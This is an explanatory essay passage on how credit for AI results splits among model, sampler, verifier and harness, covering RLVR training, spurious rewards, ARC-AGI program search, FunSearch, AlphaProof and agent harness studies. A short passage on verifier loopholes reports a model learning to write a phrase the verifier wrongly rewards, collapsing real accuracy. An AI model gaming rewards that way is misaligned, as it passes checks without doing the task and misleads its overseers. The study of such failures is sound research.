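Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

The update makes the tokens of the accepted answers more probable and those of the rejected answers less probable, in proportion to the advantages. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the token contributes

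min{ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A}

to the quantity that training maximises. The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With c = 0.2, training gains nothing more from a token in an accepted answer once its probability has risen by 20%. The updated model then writes the next batch of answers.

Best-of-8 would have returned one of the two right answers without changing the model. As an idealised case, suppose each round of training made the model's single answers as accurate as having an oracle pick the best of 8 samples. A 5% chance of success would rise to 34% after one round and 96% after two, the same as having the oracle pick from 64 samples of the original model. Real updates achieve much less, as Yue and colleagues' sampling efficiency gap indicates.

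Training also needs some right answers to start from. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) applied GRPO with groups of eight to OLMo-2-0425-1B, a base model with one billion parameters, on GSM8K questions. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model was right 0.08% of the time, so about 99.4% of groups would contain only failures, leaving about 40 useful groups in a run of 6,400. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, which was enough for training to work. The prompt therefore deserves some of the credit for what the model later learned.

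### Two readings and a test on unseen problems

On one reading, training only saves effort, because the base model, sampler and answer key together could already find right answers. On the other, training gave the model a reliable tendency to favour right answers over wrong ones, which the base model lacked.

A third possibility is that the model has memorised which answers to the training questions the verifier accepted. Testing on unseen problems rules this out, because the verifier never judged an answer to them. After 80 updates, Hou's model improved from 18.3% to 44.4% on 1,319 test questions, with one sampled answer per question. Better formatting can't explain much of the gain, since 94% of the base model's responses already had the required format.

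Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also excluded answers memorised in pretraining, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on arithmetic expressions generated after Qwen2.5's release. With correct rewards, accuracy rose steadily and passed what they regard as the base model's ceiling. In their MATH-500 experiments, they estimate that ceiling by pass@16, which allows far fewer tries than the 1,024 Yue and colleagues used. The base model might still match the trained model if given more tries.

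These results support the second reading in one respect. The trained model gives right answers more often even on problems where nothing selects them, so the tendency must be general and in the parameters. But the results don't show that the model has learned to judge answers, because a model can succeed more often just by making fewer slips or using a method that suits it. Lu and colleagues found that trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers than base models did.

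Better results on unseen problems don't refute the first reading either. Yue and colleagues also tested on problems outside the training set, and their base model caught up with the trained one when it had enough tries and an oracle.

### One verifier used for selection and for training

Hou also compared the two uses of a verifier directly. For selection, the base model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, and the verifier chose one. For training, the same verifier supplied the rewards. Hou then made the verifier worse, either by reversing a fixed share of its verdicts at random or by having it check only the format of a response.

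The table shows the accuracy of each use and the gain that remained, as a percentage of the gain with correct verdicts. Where a cell has two figures, they come from training runs with different random seeds.

| Verifier | Best-of-32 | Gain kept by selection | One try after training | Gain kept by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1%, 45.9% | 91%, 106% |
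| 30% reversed | 28.7% | 14% | not tested on these questions | 61%, 83% |
| 50% reversed | 21.1% | under 1% | not tested | not tested |
| Format only | 21.3% | under 1% | 26.0%, 22.5% | 30%, 16% |

Without selection, the base model was right on 20.9% of the 512 questions. The accuracies in the second and fourth columns come from different questions, so only the shares of the gain can be compared. The training shares at 30% come from a third set of questions and were measured after 60 updates.

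When 10% of verdicts were reversed, selection lost 43% of its gain, while training showed no measurable loss. The evidence on training is thin. Only one training run used correct verdicts, and the two runs with 10% reversed differed by almost four points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss. It also tested only one very small model on school arithmetic.

### Why random errors do less damage in training

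Choosing among samples on a hard question depends on very few verdicts. If the model is right on 5% of tries, a perfect verifier finds a right answer among 32 samples 81% of the time. A verifier that gets 10% of its verdicts wrong accepts about 1.4 right samples and 3 wrong ones on average, and a random choice among the accepted samples is right only about 32% of the time.

Training combines many more verdicts. Each of Hou's updates used 256 samples, and the full run used 20,480. A verifier with a 10% error rate would misjudge about 2,000 of them, but random errors tend to cancel out because they favour no particular behaviour, leaving the correct verdicts to consistently reinforce whatever leads to right answers.

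The advantage formula gives some further protection. If η is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the verifier reverses its verdict with probability ε, then the average reward is

E[r | η] = (1 − 2ε)η + ε.

The added ε disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The factor 1 − 2ε shrinks the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8 at ε = 0.1, but right answers still receive more. At ε = 0.5 the difference is zero, and the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

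Contrary to Hou's argument, dividing by the standard deviation does not cancel the shrinkage exactly, because reversed verdicts change individual rewards from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 rather than shrinking every reward by the same factor. In a large group where a quarter of the answers are right, reversing 10% of the verdicts raises the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.458. The average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers falls by about 24%, from 2.31 to 1.75. Adam, the optimiser Hou used, compensates for uniform shrinkage because it scales each update by the typical size of recent ones. It can't remove the extra random variation, which may explain the larger losses at 30%.

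Other experiments found that training tolerated verifier errors less well. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers in RLVR. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions. In another study, reversing verdicts on 10% of individual samples lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

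*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the model and subject. The experiment replaced correct answers in the training data with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Replacing up to 70% of the labels did little harm to Qwen's performance in mathematics and science, but replacing 50% lowered its performance on graph problems. Llama learned the wrong labels almost as fast as the right ones, which suggests memorisation.

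Training can also do worse than selection if the verifier has a loophole that the model can learn to use. Suppose the verifier accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and the base model writes the phrase once in a thousand samples. A batch of 32 samples would contain the phrase only about 3% of the time, so selection would seldom suffer, and each wrong acceptance would spoil only one answer. But a wrong acceptance during training can change the model's later answers to every question. Once the phrase has been rewarded, the model writes it more often and is rewarded more often. In one controlled experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with correct verdicts.

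### Learning from verdicts or from correct examples

A model can also learn from worked solutions without having its own attempts scored. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare the two approaches mathematically. Their "verifier-free" method trains the model to imitate n correct solutions from an expert. Their "verifier-based" method uses n of the base model's own attempts, each with a score, and has no access to the expert's solutions.

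Each attempt has a budget of H tokens. It scores nothing until it reaches a correct solution and then earns one point per remaining token, so faster solutions score higher. The comparison depends on two properties of the base model:

- Heterogeneity means that its solutions vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer.
- Anti-concentration means that, on every problem, it has a reasonable chance of exceeding its own average score by a certain margin.

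Setlur and colleagues compare each method with the best expert whose behaviour stays close to the base model's. They prove that when both properties hold, imitation can fall short of this expert by an amount on the order of H/√n, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most on the order of H/n. With H = n = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these amounts are 100 points and 1 point. If n grows in proportion to H, the difference between the methods grows like √H.

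The result holds because an imitator must copy fast and slow solutions alike, without scores to mark the fast ones as better. It is a worst-case bound for imitation under stated conditions, so it doesn't imply that a model always learns more from verdicts than from examples.

The name "verifier-free" can mislead, because something has to check that the expert's solutions are correct. In a test with GPT2-xl, an older OpenAI model, the researchers got expert solutions by sampling from the base model until an attempt passed a correctness check. Both methods therefore learned from a verifier, one through examples it had filtered and the other through its scores on all attempts.

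GPT2-xl had to write a sequence containing five particular symbols in a row, which a hidden rule determined from the question. Reinforcement learning nearly matched the expert over a wide range of budgets, while imitation fell further behind as the budget grew. When the base model's solutions varied little, imitation did better than reinforcement learning, probably because the trained verifier became less accurate.

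Setlur and colleagues ran a larger test on MATH with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used best-of-N with a trained verifier because reinforcement learning with long outputs would have taken too much compute. Best-of-N matched the imitation-trained models with about an eighth of the tokens. Imitation was 2.1 percentage points ahead on the problems with the least varied solutions, and best-of-N was 4.7 points ahead on those with the most varied. But best-of-N still uses its verifier during the test, so this result measures the model and verifier together. Only the GPT2-xl experiment compares trained models that answer alone.

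Yue and colleagues found that distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers experts close to the base model and not a much stronger teacher.

### Rewards unrelated to correctness

Training can improve a model without giving it any information about right answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before training.

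| Reward | Which outputs receive it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each output with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Mao and colleagues proved that random rewards contain no information about correctness, so this improvement can't have come from the verdicts.

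The result depends heavily on the model family. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefited much less on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data ended. Rewards other than correct ones changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a useful method it didn't always use. Before training, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code above 90%. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without training. The same opening lowered the score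 of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

With correct rewards, by contrast, the share of answers containing code rose at first, then fell as the model became more accurate without code. This suggests that correct rewards did more than make the model use its existing code method more often.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. Without clipping, random advantages should average out to zero. With the clipping parameter c = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 1.2%, while a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can't reach, so clipping restricts increases in rare choices more than in common ones. Runs without clipping didn't reliably reproduce the gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

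### Memorised problems and low starting scores

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen's gains from random rewards come mainly from memorised test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the figure was zero for both. When they trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers made it worse.

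They also found that Qwen's usual chat format made the untrained base model perform much worse. Some of the apparent gain from training therefore only recovered the score the model could already achieve without that format. Similarly, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations and show where the baselines were too low. Training should at least beat what the untrained model achieves with a simple prompt containing examples.

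But memorised problems can't explain every gain from random rewards. Mao and colleagues trained successive versions of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems and tested them on others. An early version gained less than one point with either correct or random rewards. A version from near the end of pretraining started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones. A slightly later version, trained on more task-focused data, gained 26.8 points on average with random rewards.

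The first two versions show that the model and the verdicts both matter. The same correct verdicts hardly helped the early version, and the later version gained little without them. In a further test, two versions trained on identical sampled answers with identical random rewards, and the later one gained more, so the quality of the samples alone can't explain the difference.

The results also depended on the prompt. When Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one version rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, it never scored above 23%. Random rewards can apparently strengthen a general way of answering maths problems even when training contains no real problems.

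The gains varied widely. The 26.8-point average came mostly from four of eight runs, which finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from that later stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded ten points for only three. Reporting the best run also reintroduces selection, because someone needs graded problems to identify it. Choosing among eight runs, like choosing a sampler's settings, can't supply the answers to a whole test set. A run that reaches 77.5% is therefore evidence of what further training can bring out of the model, but training with random rewards alone doesn't identify that run.

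### Rewards from the model's own votes

Majority-vote rewards also need no answer key, but they depend on which answers the model already favours. The rewards can still be more accurate than the majority answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer was wrong, most wrong answers differed from it, so they correctly received no reward.

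Training a model on its own majority votes can reinforce its mistakes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that this training improved performance at first and then made it rapidly worse. The accuracy of the votes kept falling before performance declined, as each update made wrong majority answers more common. Removing the wrong majority answers stabilised training, but identifying them requires knowing the right answers.

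## Disputes over credit in systems that generate and test

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier's feedback to update a model's parameters. Other systems leave the model unchanged and run a verifier on every new problem, which makes it harder to say whether the model or the whole system solved the problem. Swapping one component while keeping the others fixed can settle part of the dispute.

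### Thousands of programs for each puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has a few worked examples, typically three, in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and has two attempts. The puzzles are easy for people, but *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o solved only 5% of a semi-private set of 100 when asked for the answer directly.

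In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, got far better results from GPT-4o by having it write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. He ran the programs on the worked examples and selected among them by how well they reproduced the example outputs. GPT-4o also repaired the most promising failed programs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), his system scored 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

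This verifier uses the worked examples that come with each puzzle, so the system needs no answer key or hidden tests. Its 43% is therefore the score a user would get in two attempts, whereas a pass@2048 score would need someone to pick out the right answer. But checking against the examples can miss a wrong program. A program that gets 20% of possible grids wrong still has a 51% chance of getting three examples right.

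Choosing one of 2,048 finished programs conveys at most 11 bits, while a 10×10 grid with ten possible colours per square holds 332 bits, so the choice alone could not have supplied the answer. This comparison somewhat overstates GPT-4o's contribution, because many rules leave most of the grid unchanged and even a crude guesser would copy those squares. The repairs also let later programs respond to earlier failures, so the examples could contribute more than 11 bits. Still, random Python code would almost never reproduce three grids.

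The rise from 5% with direct answers from GPT-4o to 43% with Greenblatt's system doesn't measure the verifier's contribution either, because he also asked for programs instead of grids, put a lot of work into the prompts, and added the repairs.

### Chollet's reading of the result

Chollet and his co-authors classify Greenblatt's method as program synthesis (an automatic search for a program that meets a specification) guided by a language model. Chollet had suggested in 2019 that a system could solve ARC this way. In Knoop and Chollet's *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024), Chollet compares a language model to a database of memorised programs, which a prompt retrieves. He thinks adapting to a new problem requires searching through combinations of basic operations, which the model alone doesn't do. Some readers of Greenblatt's post similarly objected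 that a language model with added software and program search is not the same thing as a language model.

Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize competition with Chollet, compares the result to brute force. Greenblatt's accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. Chollet and colleagues estimate that reaching 85%, the competition's target, would take about 100 million programs per puzzle. That is 15.6 doublings from 2,048, so their estimate implies a gain of about 2.7 points per doubling.

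ARC Prize explains this pattern by saying that accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute if the search has an external verifier that contains the answer. An answer key fits that description better than ARC's worked examples do, because the examples limit which rules are possible but don't contain the output for the new grid. Generating more programs can't help choose between two rules that both fit the examples.

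Chollet's strongest evidence is that brute-force search without a language model also does well. The winning 2020 entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, and all the 2020 entries combined solved 49%. The best single brute-force entry has since solved 40%. Chollet and colleagues conclude that program search guided by a language model had not yet clearly beaten brute force.

Comparing GPT-4o with brute-force search comes close to testing the system with the model removed, since it replaces the source of the programs and keeps the worked examples as the verifier. But brute-force entries have human knowledge built in, because they combine operations from a small language that people designed for these puzzles, whereas GPT-4o wrote ordinary Python. The scores also come from different sets of puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe the amounts of computation as comparable, although the leaderboard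 Greenblatt entered allowed about 1,000 times as much as the one for the private puzzles. If he used much of that, the comparison is even less favourable to GPT-4o.

*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (Berman, 2024) describes a later system that changed both the model and the search. It replaced GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used an evolutionary search, which develops new candidates from earlier ones. The system scored 53.6%, 10.6 points more than Greenblatt's. Sonnet also scored higher than GPT-4o when asked directly, at 14% against 5%, so the 10.6-point gain doesn't show how much the new search contributed.

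Knoop and Chollet also treat efficiency as part of intelligence. People consider a handful of possible rules and check them, and ARC Prize writes that a system does not appear intelligent if it first needs a hundred guesses. This is an argument for judging a model by its success rate on single tries. Someone who thinks GPT-4o deserves more credit can accept this argument and still point out that the model's programs were far better than random ones. Chollet and colleagues conclude that in practice a score belongs to an approach together with its computing budget, because any search can score higher with more compute.

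ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best systems. ARC Prize has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The same arrangement can produce new results. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented FunSearch in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023). One problem they gave it was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three points on a line. The largest cap set previously known in eight dimensions had 496 of the grid's 6,561 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

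The model wrote a short function that gives every point a priority, rather than listing the points itself. A fixed program written by the researchers then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. An evaluator scored each function by the size of the resulting set, and high-scoring functions went into later prompts as examples for the model to improve on. A run took on the order of a million samples.

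The evaluator can confirm that a set of 512 points contains no line, but it has no correct answer to compare against and can't determine whether a larger set exists. Its scores also influence what the model writes next, so it can contribute more information than it would by choosing once from a finished list.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues mainly used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and compared it with the open model StarCoder. They report that the results did not depend much on which model they used, provided it had been trained on enough code. This moves credit away from Codey in particular and towards the search, the evaluator and the researchers' fixed program. It doesn't show that the search would work without a model that writes code.

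AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), depends more on the model than FunSearch does. It uses Gemini models to edit whole programs instead of one short function. The researchers report that it needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch used millions, and that it benefits from stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method of applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice.

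The researchers tested which components mattered by removing or limiting them one at a time on two mathematical problems. One test removed the evolutionary search, so the model always started from the original program. Another used only a small language model. Others removed the background information from the prompt or restricted how much of the program the model could change. Each change made the results worse.

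Tests that remove the model or the search show that both contributed, but they can't divide the credit into shares. If a result needs both, removing either one loses it, so the same test would justify giving all the credit to either. For matrix multiplication, the model improved a program that itself searches for algorithms by numerical optimisation, and much of the work of finding them happened when that program ran.

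### A proof checker as the verifier

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and the combined score reached the silver-medal standard. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

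Hubert, Mehta and colleagues gave a full account of AlphaProof in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). During training, AlphaProof received rewards for proofs that Lean verified, and Lean also checked its attempts during the competition. For the hardest problems, the system also generated many variations of the problem and continued training on them before it found a proof. The model that solved such a problem therefore differed slightly from the one that started on it, because it had learned from more of Lean's checks.

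Under the removal test, Lean can't be credited with finding the proofs, because random text would practically never form a proof of an olympiad problem. But besides judging finished proofs, Lean displays what remains to be proved after each step, and the search uses this to decide what to try next. People also deserve some credit, since they translated the competition problems into Lean by hand.

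### Two scores for one model on the same day

More recent disputes are often about the harness, the software around a model that selects the model's input, carries out its actions, and determines when it should retry or stop. Harnesses matter most when a model has to work through a long series of steps.

ARC-AGI-3 is a later benchmark from ARC Prize in which a system must explore interactive environments and work out what to do. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. OpenAI claimed that Astra had saturated the benchmark. The Next Web headlined its report *OpenAI's AGI Number Came from a Harness, Not the Model*, and ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare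 Astra with other models.

The headline goes too far because Astra reached 62.7% without the harness, which accounts for the 37-point difference between the two scores. That difference is also specific to Astra with this harness, and predicting how the same features would affect another model would require testing them together.

Managing context is different from supplying information about correctness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into six parts and treats the context manager separately from verification. A context manager determines which earlier observations remain in the model's input, for example by summarising old ones. It may keep earlier findings available to the model, but it adds no information about the right answer. A harness that runs hidden tests and lets the model retry until they pass does add that information,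 and the resulting score depends on an oracle. Harnesses fall between these two cases if they prompt the model to check its own work or run tests that any user would have.

If the Provider Adapter only manages context, then Astra's higher score did not come from an answer key. Someone could reasonably credit the 99.9% to Astra combined with a better memory system, which a user could also have. Comparing that score with another model's score on the Standard harness would still be unfair.

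### Crossing models with harnesses

Researchers can separate a model's effect from its harness's by running each of several models with each of several harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, did this on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for every combination. The first harness was minimal, with no special support. The second compressed the context, simplified the tool descriptions, and retried failed tool calls. The third added self-checks after every step, detection of repeated mistakes, output validation, and the ability to return to an earlier state.

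| Model | Minimal harness | Better context and retries | Added checks and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5.0. They calculated that harnesses accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as models. The ratio partly reflects the study's design, since they chose models of similar ability and harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate, and they don't claim that it holds generally.

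Which model scored higher also depended on the harness. Taking two models and two harnesses at a time gives nine comparisons, and the models' order reversed in six of them. But three of these reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

The two steps between harnesses help separate the effect of context from that of checking. The first step, mostly changes to context and tools, added 4.8 points on average, and the second, mostly checks and recovery, added 5.2. GLM-5.1 gained nine points from the second step, but Kimi K2.6 gained only 1.5. The description of these checks doesn't mention the benchmark's hidden tests, so the gain appears to come from self-checking and recovery rather than from an oracle. Because the second step introduced several features together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of self-checking.

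Some published cases involve no added checking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite one from the software company Vercel, where cutting a model's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

A larger study gives a less one-sided result. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses with each of four models and ran every task four times. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest average scores, calculated from the paper's results. The first column of figures gives the difference between harnesses with the same model, averaged over the four models, and the second gives the difference between models with the same harness, averaged over the four harnesses.

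| Benchmark | Effect of changing the harness | Effect of changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| LOCA-Bench, planning with long contexts | 44.4 points | 24.5 points |
| SWE-bench-45, software repairs | 21.8 points | 27.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2, command-line tasks | 10.5 points | 15.9 points |
| VitaBench, service tasks over several turns | 7.4 points | 21.5 points |

The harness mattered more on LOCA-Bench, where managing a long context is a large part of the task, but the model mattered more on the other three benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found instead that the harness mattered more on software repairs. The models in the larger study differed more in ability, and a wider range makes the choice of model look more important. Neither study therefore shows what share of agents' performance comes from harnesses in general.

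No harness was best for everything. MiniMax M3 scored 87.0% on LOCA-Bench with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 12.7% with Pi CLI. But Codex CLI was its worst harness on the software repairs, where it scored 30.6%, compared with 62.8% with OpenCode. DeepSeek beat MiniMax on those repairs by more than five points when both used Codex CLI, but MiniMax led by more than 30 when both used OpenCode.

A harness can also hide what a model can do. On ClawMark, a set of office-style tasks that extend over several days, Kimi K2.7 scored about 12 out of 100 with Codex CLI and Pi CLI, but 70 with OpenCode. Nearly all the low-scoring runs ended normally, so crashes don't explain the difference. In 40.5% of the Pi CLI runs, Kimi's reasoning at some point described an action that the model then failed to issue, but those runs scored only about a point lower than the rest, so this can't explain most of the loss either.

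Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also report the best of the four attempts at each task, as judged by the benchmark's own evaluator, which amounts to selection by an oracle. For MiniMax on LOCA-Bench with Pi CLI, this selection raised the score from 12.7% to 21.3%. Switching the harness to Codex CLI raised the score from 12.7% to 87.0% without any selection. In this case, changing the harness improved the score far more than choosing among four attempts could, so a low pass@k with one harness is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

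## Where to draw the system boundary when defining latent ability

Anyone who claims that a base model had an ability all along chooses a system boundary, often without stating it, by deciding which components count as "the model". The same samples can support or undermine the claim, depending on that boundary. Researchers can measure how a score changes when they swap the model, sampler, verifier or harness, but no measurement determines which of these belong inside the boundary.

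### Five boundaries

| Boundary | "The model can solve this problem" means | What would refute it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | A single answer is right at a stated rate | The measured rate is lower | Predicting what a user who asks once will get |
| Sampling alone | Some sampler that uses no outside information returns the right answer | All samplers of a stated kind fail within a stated budget | Finding out what a base model's probabilities favour |
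| Self-checking | The model picks out the right answer from its own samples | It returns wrong answers, or accepts right and wrong ones equally often | Deciding how far to trust a model that works unsupervised |
| Verifiers in use | The model succeeds with the tests and tools its users will have | With only those checks, the system returns wrong answers or none | Choosing a system for a job, or assessing risk |
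| Oracle | At least one of k samples is right | None of the k samples is right | Estimating what a better selector or further training could gain |

Claims about rare successes take a lot of evidence to refute. Ruling out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 failures in a row, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. With an oracle and no stated number of samples k, such a claim is practically impossible to refute, because a defender can respond to any run of failures by asking for more samples.

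Sampling alone needs a further restriction, because a "sampler" that ignored the model and solved the problem with its own program would not use an answer key either. The sampler should only draw, reweight and compare the model's outputs, as majority vote and power sampling do. Even then, a claim at this boundary is easier to confirm than to refute, because one successful sampler is enough to support it, while a failed one leaves many others untried.

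A high score with an oracle doesn't guarantee that a model can check its own answers. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a task with M possible actions, all but one of them good. The generator picks actions at random, so with M = 1,000 it is right 99.9% of the time, but its samples don't indicate which action is bad, no matter how many it draws.

### One hundred problems

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems with three-digit answers, from 000 to 999. On a single try, the model is right with probability 0.5 on 20 of them, 0.01 on 30, and 0.001 on the remaining 50, where it does no better than uniform guessing. Its expected score with ordinary decoding is

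20 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.001 = 10.35, or about 10%.

The score for a majority vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the most common wrong answer to each problem has a probability of 20%, a vote over 1,024 samples finds the right answer to almost all of the 20 easiest problems and almost none of the others, so it scores about 20%. If the wrong answers were instead spread evenly over the other 999 numbers, the vote would also solve most of the 30 middle problems and score about 48%.

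Suppose the model checks its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, and returns the first answer it accepts. It scores 21%. If it accepted only 1% of its wrong answers, it would score 38%.

With an oracle and 1,024 tries, the system solves all 20 of the easiest problems, nearly all of the 30 middle ones, and about 32 of the 50 hardest, for a pass@1024 of 82%. If the successes on the hardest problems are guesses and a check of the reasoning rejects them, the score falls to 50%.

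| Boundary | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 10% |
| Sampling alone, by majority vote | 20% |
| Self-checking, accepting 10% of wrong answers | 21% |
| Self-checking, accepting 1% of wrong answers | 38% |
| Verifiers in use | about 20% to 82%, depending on the check |
| Oracle, 1,024 tries | 82% |
| Oracle that also rejects invalid reasoning | 50% |

Verifiers in use vary widely in performance because some problems have answers that are easier to check than others. If a problem asks for a number that satisfies an equation, the user can substitute each candidate into the equation and do as well as an oracle. If it asks how many ways some objects can be arranged, substitution doesn't work, and the user may have nothing better than a vote among the candidates.

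The dispute over latent ability is mainly about the 30 middle problems. The model is ten times as likely as a guesser to solve each of them, which accounts for 3.3 of the answer's 10 bits, but something else has to find the right answer among about a hundred samples. The 50 hardest problems add 32 points to pass@1024 without showing any ability. They also use most of the computation. If the oracle stopped each search at the first right answer, these problems would take 91% of the benchmark's roughly 35,000 tries.

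Formal definitions of capability set the boundary implicitly, through a threshold or an average. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as feasible for a model if its success probability reaches a threshold δ, to separate stable ability from lucky guesses. With δ = 0.1, the model here can solve 20 problems, and with δ = 0.005 it can solve 50. The definition allows any δ above zero, so whether the model is credited with the other 30 problems depends on the choice of δ.

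*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as average performance that is significantly above a baseline and survives small changes to the questions and prompts. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. By this definition, the model is capable on the benchmark as a whole, since it averages 10% and a guesser averages 0.1%, but that average doesn't show whether the model can solve any particular problem.

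### The case for a wider boundary

A model without a sampler outputs no text. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the function that scores the possible next tokens. The sampler, prompt and tokenizer then count as background conditions, like the lighting when someone tries to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Harding and Sharadin regard the choice of boundary as largely conventional. They suggest treating a component as part of the model to the extent that evaluators keep it the same in every evaluation, and they think very complex added software can amount to a new model. Anyone who credits a model with solving a problem has therefore already included something besides its parameters, so a defender of a wider boundary can reasonably ask why the boundary should come immediately after the sampler.

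We also credit people with what they do using tools. A mathematician who needs paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers can still multiply them, and a programmer who fixes a first draft after it fails its tests can still write the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) describes Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on someone's internal constitution, and wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. An exact duplicate of a person would share their narrow abilities. Likewise, two copies of a base model have the same narrow abilities, but a copy connected to a proof checker has wide abilities that the other lacks.

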